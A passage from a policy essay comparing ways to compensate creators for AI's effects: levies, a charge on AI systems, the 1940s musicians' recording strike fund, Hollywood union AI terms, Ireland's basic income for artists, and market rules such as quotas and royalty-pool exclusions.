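Pasquale, Malone and Ting (2025), in *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use*, instead propose a "learnright", an exclusive right to license works for AI training, alongside the existing rights to copy and distribute them. Owners could use it to claim a share of AI revenue without first winning a fair use argument. An author who still held the copyright in her novels could refuse to license them. The flat-fee translator would be no better off, because the learnright would belong to the copyright holder.

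A legislature can give people a share of a levy without making them owners. Pasquale and Sun cite a 1992 American law that imposed a levy, normally 2 per cent of the wholesale price, on certain digital audio recorders. Out of every $1,000 raised, the statute gives about $27 to session musicians and backing singers and $256 to featured artists, whether or not they own the recordings. The recordings' owners get $384, and songwriters and music publishers share $333. But the law raised little money. A court ruled in 1999 that it did not cover an early MP3 player, and most people went on to copy music with devices that were not subject to the levy.

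### A charge on finished AI systems

Senftleben (2025) proposes in *Win-Win* that developers train freely and pay a charge once they market a finished system. The charge would apply to any system whose output could replace human work. Officials could test for this by asking whether copyright law would count the output as original if a person had made it. They would judge the system as a whole, so nobody would need to trace a particular picture to the works behind it. A fully licensed image generator could also owe the charge, since it may replace illustrators just as well as an unlicensed one.

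The money would go to collecting societies, which gather royalties for many authors. They could divide it by type of work, giving more to fantasy writers, for example, if users often asked for fantasy. They could also put it into social and cultural funds that pay for new projects.

To justify giving authors a claim on AI output that copies none of their work, Senftleben borrows an idea that the German scholar Adolf Dietz published in 1990. Dietz wanted the "community of living and creating authors" to share in the income from works whose copyright had expired, because publishers were profiting from dead authors' work while many living authors were poor. Under this approach the claim belongs to authors as a group, so an author who has sold all her copyrights could still benefit.

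European law already allows something similar for private copying. Austria put a levy on blank recording media and required a collecting society to spend half the proceeds on social and cultural institutions. The EU's Court of Justice accepted the arrangement in a 2013 case involving Amazon, provided that the institutions actually benefited the people entitled to the money and did not discriminate against foreigners. The court recognised that nobody could calculate how much each author lost when people copied music at home, and Senftleben thinks the same is true of AI.

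Techdirt's *Copyright Licensing For AI Training Won’t Make Anything “Fair”* objects that the money would go to inefficient collecting societies or large companies, and creators would see very little of it. Senftleben answers that the societies already pay their members and could add the AI money to these payments at little extra cost, or use it to finance projects without calculating individual shares.

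They would still have to choose between helping many people slightly and a few people a lot. If a $500 million fund paid 2 million creators equally, each would get $250. Grants of $25,000 could support 20,000 of them for a year but would leave nothing for the other 99 per cent.

Users would probably pay part of the charge through higher prices. Senftleben says the charge could in theory be high enough to cancel AI's cost advantage, but one that high would raise little money. Suppose customers make a million pictures a year at 4 cents each. A 4-cent charge that halved demand would raise $20,000. A $20 charge might leave only 500 sales and raise $10,000, and the AI picture would still cost about a tenth of an illustrator's $200. The customers priced out would include charities and beginners who could never have afforded an illustrator.

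Senftleben's scheme would also let developers train on any work without consent. An illustrator who would refuse to license her work at any price would have less power to prevent training than under a licensing rule, though a fund might pay for her next exhibition.

### The strike that paid other musicians

American musicians won a fund of this kind in the 1940s. It paid thousands of players who had never made a record.

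By then, radio stations and jukeboxes were playing records where they might once have hired a band. Musicians received nothing more when a station played their recordings, and a court ruled in 1940 that they could not stop stations from broadcasting records the stations had bought. James Petrillo, president of the American Federation of Musicians, said that nowhere else "does the workman create the machine which destroys him", and pointed out that the coachman didn't build the automobile. *The Silence Was Deafening* (Mars, 2016), an admiring history of the dispute by a lawyer for the union's New York branch, quotes the remark.

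From 1 August 1942, Petrillo forbade the union's members to make records. In a Gallup poll, more than 70 per cent of Americans wanted the strike to end, and the government failed to stop it in court. Senators questioning Petrillo suggested that recording stars such as the bandleader Paul Whiteman were already doing well. Petrillo said he had no interest in making Whiteman richer and wanted to use him "as a club to put some of our unemployed people to work", according to a transcript published by NAB (1943), the broadcasters' association.

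The record companies had stockpiled new recordings before the ban, but the supply ran down. Decca, which had fewer in reserve, settled in September 1943. RCA Victor and Columbia held out until November 1944 and lost some of their market to Decca and other companies that had settled. Under the terms, the companies paid the union a royalty of 2.5 per cent of gross sales, according to Music Performance Trust Fund (2022).

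The union divided the money among its local branches according to their membership, which spent it on free concerts in parks, schools and hospitals. By 1947 the fund had collected about $4.5 million and paid wages to 45,000 musicians, or roughly $100 each. Small-town musicians could earn a fee even if they had never made a recording.

The arrangement left one man, Petrillo, in control of a great deal of other people's money. Motion Picture Herald (1944) printed a collection of hostile comments, including one from the New York World-Telegram that called it "Taxation without representation". In 1947 Congress outlawed direct payments of this kind to unions. Petrillo called another strike, which lasted most of 1948 and ended with a new fund independent of the union.

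The musicians who made the records complained that they had gone without recording work for more than two years, and the royalties then went to other people. Allegro's *Another Take on James Petrillo* (2016), by the session musician Jay Berliner, calls Petrillo their enemy and says many of them believed he used the fund to win re-election. Most of the people the fund paid earned their living outside music. Berliner cites a 1956 magazine report that it had divided $2.08 million among 179,000 musicians, an average of $11.60 each.

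Berliner also describes a charge that backfired. In 1951 Petrillo made television producers pay 5 per cent of a show's budget into the fund before they could hire any musicians. By 1955, 80 per cent of those shows were using recorded library music from overseas.

A group of Los Angeles musicians sued the federation and set up a rival union. In 1961 the federation agreed that half the money would go to the people who had played on the records, and it gave its members a vote on their contracts. Berliner belonged to the same trade as the rebels and admires them, but the 1961 terms support his main complaint. Petrillo's fund met the unemployed trombonist's claim to help at the expense of the recording musicians' claim to be paid for their work.

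The Music Performance Trust Fund still exists. In the year to April 2025 it supported 4,728 free performances with grants of about $4.57 million, or roughly $970 each, according to its *2024-2025 Annual Report* (2025). Grants made up 79 per cent of its spending. It also awarded 113 scholarships, so it reaches some people who are still learning to play. The fund depends heavily on three companies, which supply about 97 per cent of the record industry's contributions. It says it has distributed about $630 million since 1948, an average of some $8 million a year.

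AI developers would be harder to strike against than record companies were. Petrillo could cut off the supply of new recordings that the companies needed to sell. A music generator already trained on old recordings keeps working during a strike. A fund that AI developers pay into would therefore probably need legislation, or a union whose members the payers still have to hire.

### What actors and writers have won

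Hollywood studios still need actors and screenwriters for almost everything they make, and both groups can bargain collectively through their unions. Competition law usually prevents self-employed illustrators from doing the same. Craig cites the writer Cory Doctorow's view that unions have done more for creators' incomes than stronger copyright has.

In early 2026 the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, wanted a charge on "synthetic performers", AI-generated characters that do not copy a particular person. Fortune (2026) reports that the charge, nicknamed the "Tilly tax" after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood, would have made a synthetic performer cost as much as a real actor. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's lead negotiator, said the economic incentives had to "drive work for humans".

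The deal announced on 2 May uses a test instead of a fixed charge. Studios say they do not intend to use a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the production, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan*. They are also barred from replacing a striking actor with a digital copy of her, which protects the union's leverage in the next dispute.

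A producer who wants to use a synthetic performer must notify the union, bargain over it and show that it meets the test. If the two sides can't agree, the union can take the case to arbitration. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* explains that damages can exceed what a human would have earned. This matters because the union may lose. Suppose the part would have paid an actor $50,000 and the union has an even chance of winning. If damages were capped at the actor's pay, the producer would lose $25,000 on average, half the cost of hiring her. With damages of $100,000, the average loss would rise to $50,000, the same as her pay.

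Arbitration could therefore partly substitute for the Tilly tax, but only when the union finds out about a case and can afford to bring it. The contract also does not define "significant additional value", according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*. A studio might argue that a performer who never ages or tires has such value.

*SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger* reports a turnout of 19.3 per cent in the ratification vote, which means about 18 per cent of eligible members voted for the contract. Welk writes in *SAG-AFTRA's AI Deal Closes Key Loopholes in Hollywood Actor Protections* that some actors had wanted an outright ban on synthetic performers. The contract lasts four years, so they will probably have to wait until 2030 for another chance to strike over the issue.

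The Writers Guild had reached its own four-year deal in April. It included AI "guardrails" and money for the writers' health plan, according to Deadline's *SAG-AFTRA Board Approves 4-Year AMPTP Deal That Includes Merging Pension Funds* (2026). Under the guild's 2023 contract, which followed a 148-day strike, AI cannot count as a writer. A studio also can't require a writer to use AI, and must tell her if material it gives her was generated by AI. These terms protect a screenwriter's credit and pay even though the studio owns her script.

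Union contracts reach people who own no rights to license, but they cover only work for the companies that sign them. A producer without a SAG-AFTRA agreement can still cast a synthetic performer. The contracts also don't guarantee anyone a job. An out-of-work actor in 2027 gains from the AI terms only if those terms lead a studio to cast a human in a part and the studio chooses her.

### Ireland's basic income for artists

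Craig would rather help struggling artists through arts funding, better labour law or a universal basic income. In an interview for AI lab TL;DR's *The Copyright Trap and AI Policy*, she suggested taxing big technology companies properly and spending some of the money on culture. Senftleben worries that artists funded from general taxes may face censorship or a government that favours certain kinds of art. He prefers funds run by authors, although the musicians' experience with Petrillo shows that a union or society can also have favourites.

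Ireland has tested a way to reduce this risk. In 2022 its government began paying 2,000 artists and other creative workers €325 a week, with no conditions on the work they produced. The government chose them at random from more than 8,000 eligible applicants, so no official had to judge their work. About 1,000 other applicants formed a comparison group and received a small payment for answering the same surveys as the recipients. The pilot had a separate stream for people who had recently finished training.

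The scheme began as a response to the pandemic, not to AI, but it shows how a steady income affects artists. In a cost-benefit analysis for the government, the consultancy Alma Economics found that recipients' income from the arts rose by more than €500 a month on average, while their income from other work fell by about €280. Many evidently used the money to spend more time on their art. The payments also made them less dependent on unemployment benefit.

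Alma Economics put the benefit to society at €1.39 for every euro of net public cost. Almost €80 million of the roughly €100 million in benefits came from improvements in recipients' wellbeing. Without those, the scheme would have returned much less than it cost. Wellbeing is a real benefit, but the scheme would not pay for itself through ticket sales and taxes.

The comparison may also overstate what artists as a whole would gain from a larger scheme. If a funded illustrator wins a commission that would otherwise have gone to someone in the comparison group, the gap between the two groups widens by twice the fee, but illustrators' total income stays the same.

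In February 2026 the government announced a permanent successor, again paying €325 a week to 2,000 people for three years. At that rate the payments cost about €34 million a year. Paying all of the roughly 8,000 people eligible for the pilot would cost about €135 million a year.

A basic income reaches artists whom no copyright scheme could identify, because they don't have to show that a developer used their work or that they lost a job to AI. In Goodin's terms, it restores their means to keep creating instead of offering a substitute for creating. But it can't give them an audience or an apprenticeship, and they would still compete with the same AI products. Most people who wanted a place in the pilot didn't get one.

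### Rules for products and markets

Governments and companies can also change the rules for how AI products reach the public. These rules may cost little, but each works only for a particular kind of harm.

The EU's AI Act requires developers to put machine-readable marks in AI output, which helps websites label that output. A label helps a novelist whose readers want a human author and would otherwise buy an AI book by mistake. It does less for an illustrator whose customers, like the stock-image buyers Goldberg and Lam studied, knowingly choose AI pictures.

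Streaming services can protect musicians more directly by keeping AI tracks out of the royalty pool. In the earlier example, a licence returned only about $18,000 of the $91,000 that human musicians and their labels lost to AI tracks. Excluding those tracks, as Tidal does, would return all of it, and unsigned musicians would get their share too.

The rule depends on accurate detection. If a detector wrongly flagged one human track in a thousand, a service with 100 million human tracks would stop paying for 100,000 of them. Someone would also have to decide how the rule applies to a songwriter who sings her own words over AI-generated drums. If listeners left the service for an AI music app, the pool would shrink.

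Quotas suit markets with limited space. French law requires pop radio stations to play a minimum share of songs in French, normally 40 per cent, and at least half of these must be new releases or come from new talent. A similar quota for human-made music could guarantee airtime to beginners, who have nothing to license. EU law requires video-on-demand services to fill at least 30 per cent of their catalogues with European works. On a service with almost unlimited room, though, a catalogue quota matters little if the service never recommends the works, and it can't make anyone watch them.

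People can also have rights over their own voice and appearance, whoever owns the recordings. In 2024 Tennessee extended its law against the unauthorised commercial use of a person's likeness to cover voices. The 2025 contract for American commercials requires companies to get a SAG-AFTRA member's consent before they create a digital replica of her or train AI on her data, and to pay one and a half times the normal session fee when they use the replica to generate a performance. A singer could use such rights to stop an AI product from imitating her, even if her label had licensed her albums, but not to stop competition from a synthetic singer that doesn't sound like any particular person.

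### What governments have done so far

By late 2026, the EU, Britain and India had not adopted an AI levy that paid creators beyond the owners of copyright.

India's stalled proposal for a mandatory licence comes closest to reaching the people licence fees miss, because it would also pay creators who belong to no copyright society. Those creators would still need to hold copyright in a work, so a session musician or a newcomer would have no claim.

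The European Parliament's resolution of March 2026 asked for new rules on licensing but did not create a fund. A 2019 EU copyright directive lets copyright owners opt their works out of training, and the AI Act requires developers to respect those opt-outs and publish information about their training data. Senftleben expects these obligations to slow AI development without getting much money to individual authors. The ruling on Austria's levy suggests that a European government could spend part of a new AI charge on social and cultural institutions, if the charge itself had a legal basis.

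The British debate has also been mostly about rights owners. The government first favoured letting developers train on any work whose owner had not opted out. After strong opposition from publishers and artists, it said in March 2026 that it no longer had a preferred option. Neither an opt-out nor a licence would pay a translator or actor who had signed away her rights.

### People who want the use to stop

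Money from a fund does not help people who object to the use itself. If an author doesn't want a developer to train on her novels, a grant gives her no more control than a royalty would. Pasquale and Sun's opt-out would help her only after she had documented an infringement, so it would give her no remedy against a model that learned from her novels but never reproduced them. A learnright would let her refuse before training began.

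Refusing to let a developer train on one's work also has limits. A novelist who refuses may face just as much competition from a model trained on other people's novels. Actors who want no synthetic performers at all are asking for a product ban, which would also restrict directors and audiences who want to use the product. To justify the ban, they would need to show more than the use of somebody's work, since a developer could build a synthetic performer with the consent of everyone whose work it used.

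Each remedy therefore leaves some people or losses out:

| Harm | Remedy that fits best | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Makers own no rights | Shares fixed by law or union contract | Makers whom no contract or statute covers |
| Illustrators and writers lose commissions | Charge on AI systems, paid into a fund | Most of the lost income |
| AI performers replace actors | Union limits on their use | Productions outside the contract |
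| AI tracks reduce streaming income | Excluding them from the royalty pool | Listeners who leave for AI music |
| Beginners find fewer openings | Scholarships, trainee places, basic income | People who never get a place |
| Products imitate a voice or face | Consent rules | Characters who resemble nobody |
| A shared tradition shrinks | Paid teaching, performances and quotas | An audience that has lost interest |
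| Developers use work against its maker's wishes | A right to refuse | Competition from models trained on other work |
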